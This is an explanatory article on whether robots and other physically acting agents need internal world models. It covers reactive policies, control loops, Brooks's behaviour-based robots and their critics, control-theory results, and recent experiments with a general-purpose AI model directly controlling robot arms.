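# Do agents that act in the physical world need an internal model of it? The arguments and the evidence from robots

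## What a world representation is, and how a robot is controlled

A robot is a body with sensors, motors and a program that connects them. Some programs turn each sensor reading straight into a movement. Others keep an internal model, which is a record of where things are or a way to predict what a movement will do to them. Researchers in robotics, artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind have long disagreed about whether a robot needs such a model. Since September 2026, studies such as *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) have added evidence by letting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, choose the movements of simulated and real robot arms, with no learned robot controller between it and the arms.

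### A cup and a closed cupboard

For example, a robot arm might have a cup in its gripper. It closed a cupboard door a moment ago, and its instruction now is to put the cup in the cupboard. The camera shows the door and its handle but not the shelf inside.

A policy is the rule or network that turns observations and a goal into actions. The simplest kind that might work is a reactive policy, which uses only the current observation and the goal, with no memory or prediction: aₜ = π(oₜ, g), where oₜ is what the sensors report at time t, g is the goal and aₜ is the action. Such a policy can still carry out a task with several steps. A closed door in the image can trigger a pull on the handle, an open one can trigger a reach for the shelf, and each movement brings into view what the next one needs. But a reactive policy can't distinguish between situations that look alike and call for different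 movements. For example, a closed door looks the same whether the shelf behind it is empty or full of glasses.

An agent with a memory of the present state can tell those cases apart because it saw the shelf before the door closed. Its policy acts on a summary of everything sensed and done so far, bₜ = f(o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), which can include "glasses on the left, gap on the right". Engineers routinely build such memories. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the usual case, in which the wrist camera loses sight of a cup and the software uses motion data to update its estimate of the cup's position until the camera detects it again. If anything is moving, even plain memory requires a little prediction. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the new position with a model of how things move and corrects it with each new measurement. Its estimated uncertainty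 generally grows while the cup is hidden.

An agent can know where the glasses are without knowing what will happen when it pulls the handle. To know that, it needs to predict the effect of its action, p(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ). For example, it might predict that the door will swing into the arm's elbow from where the arm stands, or that the cup will fall if the gripper lets go with half the cup's base over the shelf's edge. The prediction need not be a picture. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person reaching for a cup anticipates its weight and shapes the hand before contact, and that this anticipation is coarse and rarely pictorial.

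In a search over predicted futures, the agent predicts where several candidate sequences of actions would lead, compares the results and carries out the best sequence. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) calls these predictions imagined rollouts. If the arm's only gripper is holding the cup, the sequence that works begins by putting the cup down on the counter, which looks like a step away from the goal. A search can find that sequence, but a reactive policy can also produce it if its training included that step. This is one reason why watching a robot succeed rarely shows which kind of controller it has.

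People who dispute whether a robot needs "a model" often have different items from this list in mind. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their definition requires a representation of the present but no prediction. In their example, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner around a living room, and its "world model" is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. Wang and colleagues use "world model" for a predictive model of how the agent and environment change, which excludes a purely reactive policy. The ambiguity goes back at least to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which popularized the phrase. Ha and Schmidhuber held that an agent benefits from a good representation of the past and present and from a good predictive model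 of the future, and they trained one large "world model" to supply a small controller with both.

A world representation is any internal state of an agent that carries information about its surroundings and that the agent uses to choose actions. A world model is a world representation that also predicts how the surroundings will change, especially in response to actions. The remembered gap on the shelf is a world representation, but prediction and search need a world model. Wang and colleagues require the model's predictions for two actions to differ in the same way as the actions' real effects. A network that generates a convincing video of a kitchen regardless of what the arm does would not meet that requirement.

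### When an internal state counts as a representation

It is easy to say that a network "represents" the cup. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word in *Use and usability*. They doubt that any one definition would satisfy every field, or even every member of their own team. For robots, three tests rule out most of the loose uses.

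To represent a cup's position, a network's internal state must carry information about it, so something in the network must vary when the position does. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen fact from the network's internal activations. This standard is easy to meet by itself, and Baker and colleagues note that a person's heart rate meets it as a representation of their excitement. The format of the information also matters. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but only after much more processing, so experimenters usually use simple probes that cannot do such processing themselves.

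The agent's behaviour has to depend on the internal state. A network might encode a cup's position in a readable form even though nothing downstream uses it. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing the state. If they shift the encoded position five centimetres to the left, the gripper should reach five centimetres to the left. In a well-known example from neuroscience, monkeys judge the overall direction of a field of moving dots, and interventions on visual area MT change their judgements. Other parts of the nervous system may carry information about the same motion without contributing to the decision.

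The state also has to stay right when the thing is out of view or conditions change. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012), a study of small simulated agents, offers a measure for the out-of-view case. It defines representation, R, as the information that internal states share with the environment once the sensors' states are known. This is written R = I(E; M | S), where E is the environment, M the internal states and S the sensors. A strictly reactive policy computes M from the current sensor readings alone, so anyone who knows S already knows M, and R is zero however rich the policy's activations are. A memory of the glasses behind the door gives an R above zero.

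That verdict is too harsh for a network that works out a cup's position in three dimensions from flat images. It seems fair to say that such a network represents the cup while the cup is in view, provided its internal state still tracks the cup when conditions change. A network trained with every cup on the same table might track only how high the cup appears in the image, and it would then misjudge the position of a cup on a lower table. Li and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up every move sequence in a stored table. It seems unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

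The requirement that a representation stay right has to allow for some errors, because somebody else may empty the shelf while the door is shut, and no memory could register that. A test is fair if it changes only what the agent had some means of knowing. Errors are also informative. When a robot hand closes on empty air, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for the internal state that made the robot act as if an object were there.

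### The control loop

A working robot repeats a cycle of sensing, choosing and executing, called the control loop. Cameras take images and encoders measure the angles of the joints. The policy turns those readings and the instruction into an action, which goes to a motor controller as a command. The motors move the arm, and the sensors deliver a new observation, which includes whatever the movement changed. The number of cycles per second is the control frequency, in hertz (Hz).

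A real robot has several such loops, one inside another, running at different speeds. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put a typical learned policy at 5–50 Hz. What it sends down is nearly always a position. A servo running at up to 1,000 Hz then turns the position into a turning force at each joint. In a simple form, which Gao and colleagues write out, the torque is

u = K(q\* − q) + B(q̇\* − q̇) + f

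where q\* is the joint angle asked for and q the angle measured, the dotted terms are the corresponding speeds, K is stiffness, B is damping, and f compensates for gravity and friction. The further the arm lags behind its target, the harder it pushes. The servo has no way of distinguishing an obstacle from a contact that the policy intended. If the policy acts as though the cupboard were open when it is shut, the arm presses the cup against the wood until something gives or a safety limit trips.

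Commands come in two main kinds. A joint-level command specifies the angle of each joint. An end-effector command specifies a target position and orientation for the robot's hand, which ordinary inverse kinematics software converts into joint movements. End-effector commands transfer more easily between robots, though the arm may be unable to reach the target, or may have several ways to reach it. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model writes a position in metres, an orientation as four numbers, and "open" or "close" for the gripper of each arm. Control runs at 25 Hz, each step moves the hand by at most 2 cm, and one request can hold a target for up to ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, before the model receives new images.

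A robot works in closed loop when new observations can alter what it does next, and in open loop when it carries out a fixed series of movements regardless. Most learned policies now combine the two by using action chunks, which are short sequences of actions chosen at once and executed before the next decision. Zhang and Deng give 50 to 300 milliseconds for one run of a large robot policy, which is longer than the 33-millisecond cycle at 30 Hz, a rate that *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) associates with contact-rich tasks. A chunk covering half a second to two seconds keeps the arm moving in the meantime, but the policy can't react to new observations while the chunk runs. If someone nudges the cup, only the servo responds, and it only holds the commanded positions. According to *FutureRTC* (2026), long chunks weaken the response to disturbances, while short ones tend to make the motion jerky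 where one chunk meets the next.

Latency is the time between an observation and the start of the action based on it. Gao and colleagues use the word only for the time until the computed result is ready, and call the time until the movement starts the age of the observation. When a robot executes actions in chunks, the later actions in each chunk are based on even older information. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the effects of delay, gives a formula for a robot that pauses while its policy computes. If the robot executes H actions from each chunk and the computation takes as long as L actions, an action is on average (H − 1)/2 + L steps behind the image it is based on. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a computation of 100 milliseconds, the average delay is four steps, or 200 milliseconds, in which an object moving at 10 cm per second travels 2 cm.

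General-purpose models are far slower. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports a 30-second simulated walking run that took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours in total. The simulator paused the physics during every call. A high control frequency reported for such a system is therefore the rate at which the motor software runs, and doesn't indicate how often the model receives new observations.

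### The models and the software around them

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A vision-language model also accepts images. Neither is designed to produce robot movements, but both can write numbers that serve as coordinates.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model trained further on robot data to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a system that expressed actions as text tokens. It also observes that most VLAs take in only the current images, instruction and joint readings. Most VLAs are therefore reactive policies in the sense above, if a single reaction may last a second or more.

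A world action model, or WAM, is a robot policy, usually built on a video generator, that learns to predict future images together with actions. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) explains that, given observations and an instruction, a VLA predicts the next chunk of actions, while a WAM predicts the actions and the future observations jointly. In some designs, according to *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), predicting the future is only an auxiliary training task, so a WAM may not forecast anything while the arm moves.

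A general-purpose model controls a robot through a harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, tools, notes and action commands. The harness built for *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has five tools, which fetch a current or past observation, supply demonstrations, execute a movement, check whether the task is complete, and end the session. The movement tool also returns new images and any remaining error in the hand's position. The harness stores every call and its result in a history that the model can consult. The model could therefore look up the shelf as it was before the door closed, so the memory needed for the cup task would be partly in this history. Harnesses differ a good deal, and the differences affect results. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of GPT-6 on robots, cites earlier work in which the performance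 of Claude models depended strongly on how they were connected to the robot.

In direct control, the general-purpose model gives the movement commands itself, with no learned robot policy beneath it, though inverse kinematics and servos may still carry them out. In assisted control, the general-purpose model supervises or instructs a separately trained robot policy or body controller. The Galbot Team ran both kinds, calling them Direct and Hybrid. In one Hybrid arrangement, a VLA called π0.5 proposes 50 steps of movement, and GPT-6 Astra either lets the robot execute the first 1 to 15 or substitutes a correction of 1 to 5 steps. Over 50 such runs, π0.5 produced 85.6% of the executed steps. Success under assisted control is therefore weak evidence about what the general-purpose model could do or represent by itself.

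### Four views

One view is that a robot can act without an internal model by looking again instead of remembering, as Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots did in the 1980s. Another is that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model, whether or not its designers built one in. Some researchers think that general-purpose language models already represent enough of the world from text and images, and mainly lack a good connection to a body. Others reply that such training leaves out contact, weight and motion, and that robots need a model trained to predict physical change.

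These views are less directly opposed than they seem, since a robot might need to remember a shelf but not need search, or need to predict a door's swing but not need a lasting map of the kitchen. The views differ on which of these capacities are necessary, and on whether they develop in a network trained for something else or require their own training. They also differ on whether the record of the world can be kept in the network, in the harness's notes, or in the scene itself, where the camera can observe it again. Finally, they differ on how much a robot can achieve by looking again when the next observation arrives late.

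## The view that a robot can act without an internal model

The best-known case for robots without internal models came from Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s. His group built such robots, which wandered around offices, followed people and collected empty drink cans. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued that an intelligent system should consist of many simple parts working in parallel. Each part would connect perception directly to action, with little need to pass descriptions of the world to the others.

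### The case against modelling first

Brooks argued against a design he called sense-model-plan-act. Such a robot senses its surroundings, builds a two- or three-dimensional model from the readings, gives the model to a planner and carries out the resulting plan. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) discusses three early examples: Shakey at the research institute SRI, the CART at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse. They were extremely slow, even though they ran on large off-board computers and worked in rooms that people had at least partly arranged for them. Most of the computing time went into perception and building the model.

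The planner then worked from the model alone, which is safe only if the room doesn't change. Shakey's builders sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Around the CART, only the angle of the sun changed, but the moving shadows still caused errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. According to Brooks, nobody extended these systems to a world where things move all the time.

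*Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes Brooks's objection that researchers did the abstraction themselves, which was the difficult part of the work, and left the program little to do but search. For example, a program of the period might contain a line of symbols stating that a person can sit on a chair, but whoever wrote that line had already decided which facts about chairs mattered.

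Brooks proposed that a robot should look again instead of remembering. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out. But the robot has to sense the world "appropriately and often enough". This is a demanding condition, and most of the problems with the view arise in cases where a robot can't meet it.

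### How the robots worked

Allen, the group's first robot, had sonar range sensors and odometry, which measures how far the wheels have carried the robot. Its program had three layers, and each could run without the layers above it.

The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had returned it, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance. A wall half a metre away pushed four times as hard as a wall one metre away. The program added up the pushes, and if the total passed a threshold, the robot moved in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it as it drove forward. With this layer alone, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then moved quickly away from them.

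The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generated a random heading and added this to the pushes from the obstacles. The sum overrode the first layer's output, but Allen still avoided obstacles because the sum included their pushes. The third layer used the sonar to find distant places and replaced the random heading with one towards one of those places. Avoiding obstacles could still take Allen off course, so this layer used the odometry to work out where the robot had gone and corrected the heading.

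Allen crossed rooms this way without a map. The method also needed very little computation. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, ran a similar three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates.

Herbert, the robot that collected drink cans, is a better illustration of using the world as a model, because its behaviours sent each other no messages. A laser-based can finder drove the robot until its arm was in line with a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. Sensors on the arm located the can, and the arm moved the hand until the can was between the fingers. The can then broke an infrared beam between them, which triggered a grasp reflex, and the grasp made the arm retract.

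Each step left the world in a state that triggered the next, so Herbert didn't need to keep track of its progress. If a person put a can between its fingers, the robot continued from there. Brooks valued this opportunism and thought it depended on the robot having no internal expectations about what would happen next. The drawback is that the reflex responded to anything that broke the beam, because Herbert had no expectation of a can to check the object against.

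### Catching a ball

Catching a ball seems to require a prediction of where the ball will land. In fact a fielder can manage without one, and the mathematics is short. Suppose a ball leaves the ground with horizontal speed v, lands after time T and meets no air resistance. For an observer standing at the landing point, at time t:

height of the ball: h = (g/2) · t · (T − t)

horizontal distance to the ball: d = v · (T − t)

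tangent of the elevation angle: tan α = h/d = g·t/(2v)

The remaining time, T − t, cancels out, so the tangent rises at the constant rate g/(2v). For a ball travelling at 20 m/s horizontally, that is 9.8/40, or 0.245 per second. The rise slows down if the observer stands too far back, and speeds up if the observer stands too close and the ball goes overhead.

A fielder who isn't standing where the ball will land can use the same quantity to get there. If the fielder runs so that tan α keeps rising at any constant rate c, the horizontal distance to the ball is d = h/(ct) = (g/2c)(T − t), which reaches zero when the ball lands. For example, a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 m/s that stays up for four seconds lands 80 metres away. A fielder waiting at 90 metres first sees the tangent rise at about 0.218 per second. To keep it rising at that rate, the fielder runs in at 2.5 m/s and covers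 the ten metres in the four seconds, without calculating the ball's speed, the flight time or the landing point.

The physicist Seville Chapman published this analysis in 1968. In the 1990s the psychologists Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled catchers and found that they ran so as to keep the tangent from speeding up or slowing down. The rule works only while the ball stays in view, and a catcher whose reaction time is long compared with the ball's flight does better by predicting the ball's path.

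The rule also needs a small amount of memory, because a single still image shows the ball's elevation but not how fast it is changing. A strictly reactive policy, which uses only the current observation, couldn't follow the rule unless one of its sensors measured motion directly. So the example shows that catching doesn't require a forecast, but not that it requires no internal state.

### The Watt governor

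The philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* uses James Watt's governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, as a model for the mind. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that has two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady spindle speed Ω, arms of length l settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by cos θ = g/(lΩ²).

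Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with one that an engineer might program today, which would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and then adjust the valve. Watt's device has no such sequence of steps, because the speed and the arms affect each other continuously and at the same time. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) defends the broader thesis that minds are also systems of this kind, which he treats as an open empirical question.

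Van Gelder denies that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, partly because standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also points out that the angle corresponds neatly to the speed only once both have settled. Bechtel disagrees in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms and a mechanical linkage moves the valve, but Bechtel argues that to understand why the whole device works, one has to see that the angle stands in for the speed and controls the valve in that role. Bechtel seems right about this modest sense of "represents". The arms lag behind a changing speed, but a thermometer also lags behind a changing temperature, and people still say that it shows the temperature.

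Having a model in the modest sense doesn't settle much, because even a more ambitious description fits the governor. Baltieri and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote equations in which the governor has a model of the steam engine and acts to reduce its prediction errors. They took this as a reason for caution, since almost any system might fit such a description. Because the description fits even two metal balls on a spindle, fitting it to a robot is weak evidence that the robot contains a world model.

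### Do timers and registers count?

Critics made a similar point about Brooks's robots, whose programs were full of registers, timers and wires carrying signals. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, observed that many of those signals varied with edges and other features of the surroundings. If that is enough to make a signal a representation, he wrote, then Brooks accepts the need for representations too.

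A stricter test is whether R, the information that internal states add to the current sensor readings, is above zero. The governor fails because its arms are the sensor. Allen's lowest layer fails because its pushes depend only on the current sonar readings. Some of the other robots pass. Squirt, a robot of about 50 grams, hid in dark corners and compared the signals from two microphones to work out the direction of a sound. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved towards where the noise had come from. Its sensor readings did not contain that direction during the silence, so the robot had to store it, whether in a register or in the way its body was facing.

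Toto built a map as it followed walls and corridors. Each time it recognized a new landmark, an unused piece of the program came to represent that landmark and formed links to the pieces representing neighboring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from the goal along these links and guided the robot from one landmark to the next. The group later added expectations based on recent context, which let Toto recover after getting lost. Because the map indicates which landmark should come next as the robot moves, it is a small world model, even though no central program reads it.

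Brooks saw no contradiction in this. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he complained that critics had misread him as allowing no representation, and he wrote that there can be representations "which are partial models of the world". He rejected complete models, explicit goals and the symbolic schemes of traditional AI. Müller's (2007) *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and that he removed central control instead. That reading fits Toto well. It also means that the title of Brooks's most famous paper overstates what his robots demonstrated. The robots are good evidence that a robot can act without a complete central model, but much weaker evidence that it can act without memory.

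### Things that are absent, in the future or abstract

Kirsh's main objection was about the limits of what such robots could do, but his paper, published in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's, first makes the view as plausible as it can. Even a jigsaw puzzle can be solved without looking ahead, because the player can test whether each piece fits, and one correct placement never spoils another. If several pieces seem possible, trying one will often reveal the detail that tells them apart. Kirsh thought that a surprising amount of activity might be like this, and that a creature able to look in the right place at the right time could replace much of its representation with good control.

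The jigsaw has two properties that make this possible. Everything that bears on the next move is in view, and no move does lasting damage. Kirsh argued that when a task lacks these properties, an agent needs reasoning or recall. He listed five kinds of task where this is likely:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, including future dangers
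- taking a point of view other than one's own, as in following a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activity, such as much of language

A robot making tea for guests may need only Brooks's kind of control to pour and stir. But it also has to count the guests, put out enough cups, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour.

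Kirsh's conclusion was about concepts, which are a stronger requirement than a world model, and his examples differ in what they require. To put out four cups for four people in the next room, a robot has to remember the number, which requires a representation of the world but no prediction. Stacking the tray for the walk seems to require prediction, unless the robot already has a habit of stacking trays well. Kirsh allows for this exception when he writes that a creature might be "pre-tuned to the future". Evolution, a programmer or training can give the creature the right reaction in advance, so that it doesn't have to predict anything itself.

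Three years later the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the objection more general in *Doing without representing?* (1994). They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, as when an agent considers what would happen if it let go of the cup. They also used the term for problems that require the agent to respond to a property with no consistent physical appearance. For example, a robot told to keep fragile things off the bottom shelf has to treat a wine glass, an egg and a phone alike, although they share no shape, colour or texture.

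Clark and Toribio thought that their opponents' favourite examples lacked both features. A governor is in constant physical contact with the speed it regulates, and a wall returns an echo for as long as the robot is near it. Success in such cases therefore indicates little about problems that have these features. The argument is strong for the first feature, as the closed cupboard shows, but less decisive for the second. A network can learn to group eggs with phones by producing an internal state common to both, and it's debatable whether that state is the representation Clark and Toribio asked for or just a well-tuned reaction.

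Brooks's partial answer was that most of what people do each day is routine activity in a fairly benign world. He used the word "puzzlitis" for the habit of testing a system on the most obscure case available, and he wrote that an elephant is worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. But some ordinary household tasks also count against his view, such as putting a cup away behind a closed door or making tea for four. Brooks would recommend that the robot open the door and look. That works if looking is quick and easy and the robot has a free hand, but it doesn't help with irreversible mistakes, such as dropping the cup.

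### The view today

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) are reactive policies, and in this respect they resemble Allen more than Shakey. Many robot developers have settled on this design, which gives some support to Brooks's view. It suggests that robots can do a great deal of manipulation without remembering the scene.

But VLAs are an odd fit for his theory in other ways. Each is a single large network, whereas Brooks wanted many small independent ones, and its reactions come from training instead of a designer's careful layering. This training is Kirsh's "pre-tuning" on a large scale. Much of the data comes from people steering a robot, who could remember and plan, so the policy can copy the results of their planning. Copying fails when a person's choice depended on something the image doesn't show. Suppose the people steered the robot to the left cupboard when they remembered that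 the right one was full, and otherwise to the right. The training data then pairs the same closed doors with two different movements, and the policy has no way to learn which is correct. Even without memory, a policy's network might internally work out a good deal about the visible scene, which experiments on trained networks could test.

VLAs also sense less often than Brooks recommended. In most of his robots, the parts of the program updated about every 0.04 seconds. A VLA that executes an action chunk lasting between half a second and two seconds goes 12 to 50 of those intervals without using a new image. It therefore acts on outdated information about the world, as Brooks complained that planners did.

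Brooks was also sceptical of hybrid systems. By 1991 other researchers were adding symbolic reasoning on top of a reactive controller, and he predicted that this would improve performance a little but only delay the point at which the reasoning system reached its limits. Assisted control, in which a general-purpose model supervises a VLA, has much the same structure, although its upper layer is a learned model that can process images rather than a set of hand-written symbols.

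Brooks continued the argument in his 2023 blog post *What Will Transformers Transform?*. He wrote that language models cannot connect their words to the real world, and that a robot taking instructions from one might as well be listening to Klingon. GPT-6 Astra now controls robot arms directly, which makes his claim look wrong, at least as a practical prediction.

Brooks's argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) has held up better. Several companies hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training them on large amounts of video of people at work. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, though their eyes and muscles worked normally. He adds that machine learning's successes in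 speech, images and text all depended on well-developed ways of capturing and preparing the data, and that nothing comparable exists for touch. GPT-6 Astra's results don't refute this, because moving a gripper to a position and closing it requires little of the information that fingertips provide. The objection is also consistent with what Brooks wrote in 1990. In his view, these robots lack the right sensors, and a better internal model wouldn't make up for that.

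## The view that any general agent must contain a model

Each of Brooks's robots had only a few tasks. Other researchers argue that an agent that can reach many different goals must contain a model of its surroundings, even if nobody designed one into it. Their best argument is a theorem published in 2025. People often cite two older results for the same conclusion, but these prove less. One comes from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals) and the other from control theory.

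### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, has become a slogan. The paper considers a regulator that responds to a system as outside disturbances change it. In one example, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird and the gun are the system, and the hunter's brain is the regulator. Conant and Ashby define the best regulation as that which gives the outcomes the lowest possible entropy, meaning that they vary as little as possible. By this definition, a hunter who always misses regulates as well as one who always hits.

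The theorem states that the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to a given state of the system, so its response is a function of the state, r = h(s). The proof starts from a regulator whose responses to the same state lead to two different outcomes. It could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response with the more common outcome, so it isn't one of the best regulators. A best regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all have the same outcome, and it loses nothing by keeping only one of them. Conant and Ashby call h a model because it maps the system's states onto the regulator's actions.

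This is a very weak sense of "model". The function h can be constant, in which case the regulator does the same thing whatever happens. In his blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the paper's title and summary the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer the state. A device that copied its input to its output would count as a model of a complicated system. Conant and Ashby also concede that some of the best regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex.

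*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model may be trivial, and it is an interpretation that an observer can choose to adopt. The same difficulty arose with Watt's governor. Li and colleagues add that the premises of the 1970 theorem are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and they see no immediate use for that theorem in studying neural networks.

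Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a robot sees a shelf, and someone tells it what to put away only after the door has closed. The robot has to store any information that a possible instruction might require. If the instructions are varied enough, and the robot succeeds as often as possible while storing as little as possible, then what it stores is equivalent to the probabilities of the different shelf arrangements given what it saw, which is a world representation but not yet a world model.

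### The internal model principle

The internal model principle is a more substantial result, though its models can be very small. Francis and Wonham proved it for linear control systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975). Consider a robot arm holding a heavy cup. If the servo pushes only in proportion to its error, the arm sags a little, because with no error there would be no extra push to support the cup. Engineers fix this by adding an integrator, a term that accumulates the error over time. The integrator's output grows until the arm reaches the right height, then stays at the value that supports the cup.

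*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) uses the integrator as a familiar example of an internal model. An integrator models a constant load because its output stays constant when its input is zero. If the load oscillated at a fixed frequency, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

A controller driven by its error receives no outside information while the error is zero. To keep the error at zero, it has to generate the right output by itself, so its dynamics must copy those of the load or the target. Wonham also states a stronger version, in which a controller whose control stays perfect when the system's parameters change slightly must have both error feedback and an internal model.

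The principle applies only to perfect control. Watt's governor, for example, has no integrator, so an engine under a heavier load settles at a slightly lower speed. The model that the principle requires covers only signals from outside, and a single stored number may be enough. A robot that satisfied the principle might still be unable to predict what would happen if it opened its gripper.

### Environments, goals and failure rates

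The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always observes the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The paper defines a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities with a limited error.

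A simple goal in this setting is to reach some state, or to take some action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is the goal depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal, and outputs an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% has to succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained or what is inside it, except that it doesn't choose its actions at random.

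The theorem states that for n greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less or handles longer goals. Even an agent that fails often lets us estimate the probabilities to any desired accuracy if it can handle long enough goals.

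### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose a robot has its gripper on the handle of a sticky cupboard door, and a pull opens the door with probability p. An observer who doesn't know p gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the left button, then pull the handle 100 times, with the door opening at most k times
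- press the right button, then pull the handle 100 times, with the door opening more than k times

After each pull, the robot has to return to the closed door, which it can always do because every state is reachable and there is no deadline. Its skill therefore doesn't affect how often the door opens, and its only real decision is which button to press. The observer repeats the offer for different values of k and records only the first press.

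As k increases, the better bet changes from "more than k" to "at most k". A competent robot switches bets when k is near the median number of openings, which is close to 100p. If it first presses the left button at k = 30, the observer estimates that p is about 0.30.

Each pull involves two sub-goals, one for pulling the handle and one for the result, and the button adds one more, so a goal with 100 pulls has depth 201. With a failure rate of 10%, and with the estimate of 0.3 in place of the unknown p, the bound is √[(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) / (200 × 0.9)], or about 0.048. Solving the inequality for p gives a range from about 0.25 to 0.35. If the depth were 100, the goal could include only 49 pulls, and the bound would be about 0.07.

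The bound is conservative. If p is exactly 0.3, the chance of at most 29 openings is 46% and the chance of at most 30 is 55%. A perfect agent therefore switches at exactly 30, and so does any agent with a failure rate of 10%, because switching anywhere else would make it fail too often. Even an agent with a failure rate of 50% has to switch between 28 and 32, because further from the median the wrong bet is much less likely to win than the right one.

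The observer can miss rare events. If a pull opened the door only once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent would bet on "at most 0" openings, and the observer would estimate p as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent limited to a finite depth need not learn such transitions. This gap is important for robots because a grasp that slips only once in a thousand tries can still break a cup.

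Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then extracted the probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least-trained agents and the shortest goals to 0.031 for the best-trained agents and long goals. The extraction worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, every agent already contained an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but the researchers didn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

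### Immediate goals, single goals and Brooks

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals that it must reach at the next step. To push a cup into a marked area with one movement, a robot has to know which push is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. An observer who saw only the robot's choices could not work out that probability, because the same choices would be as good as any others in a world where every push is equally likely to work, whatever that likelihood is.

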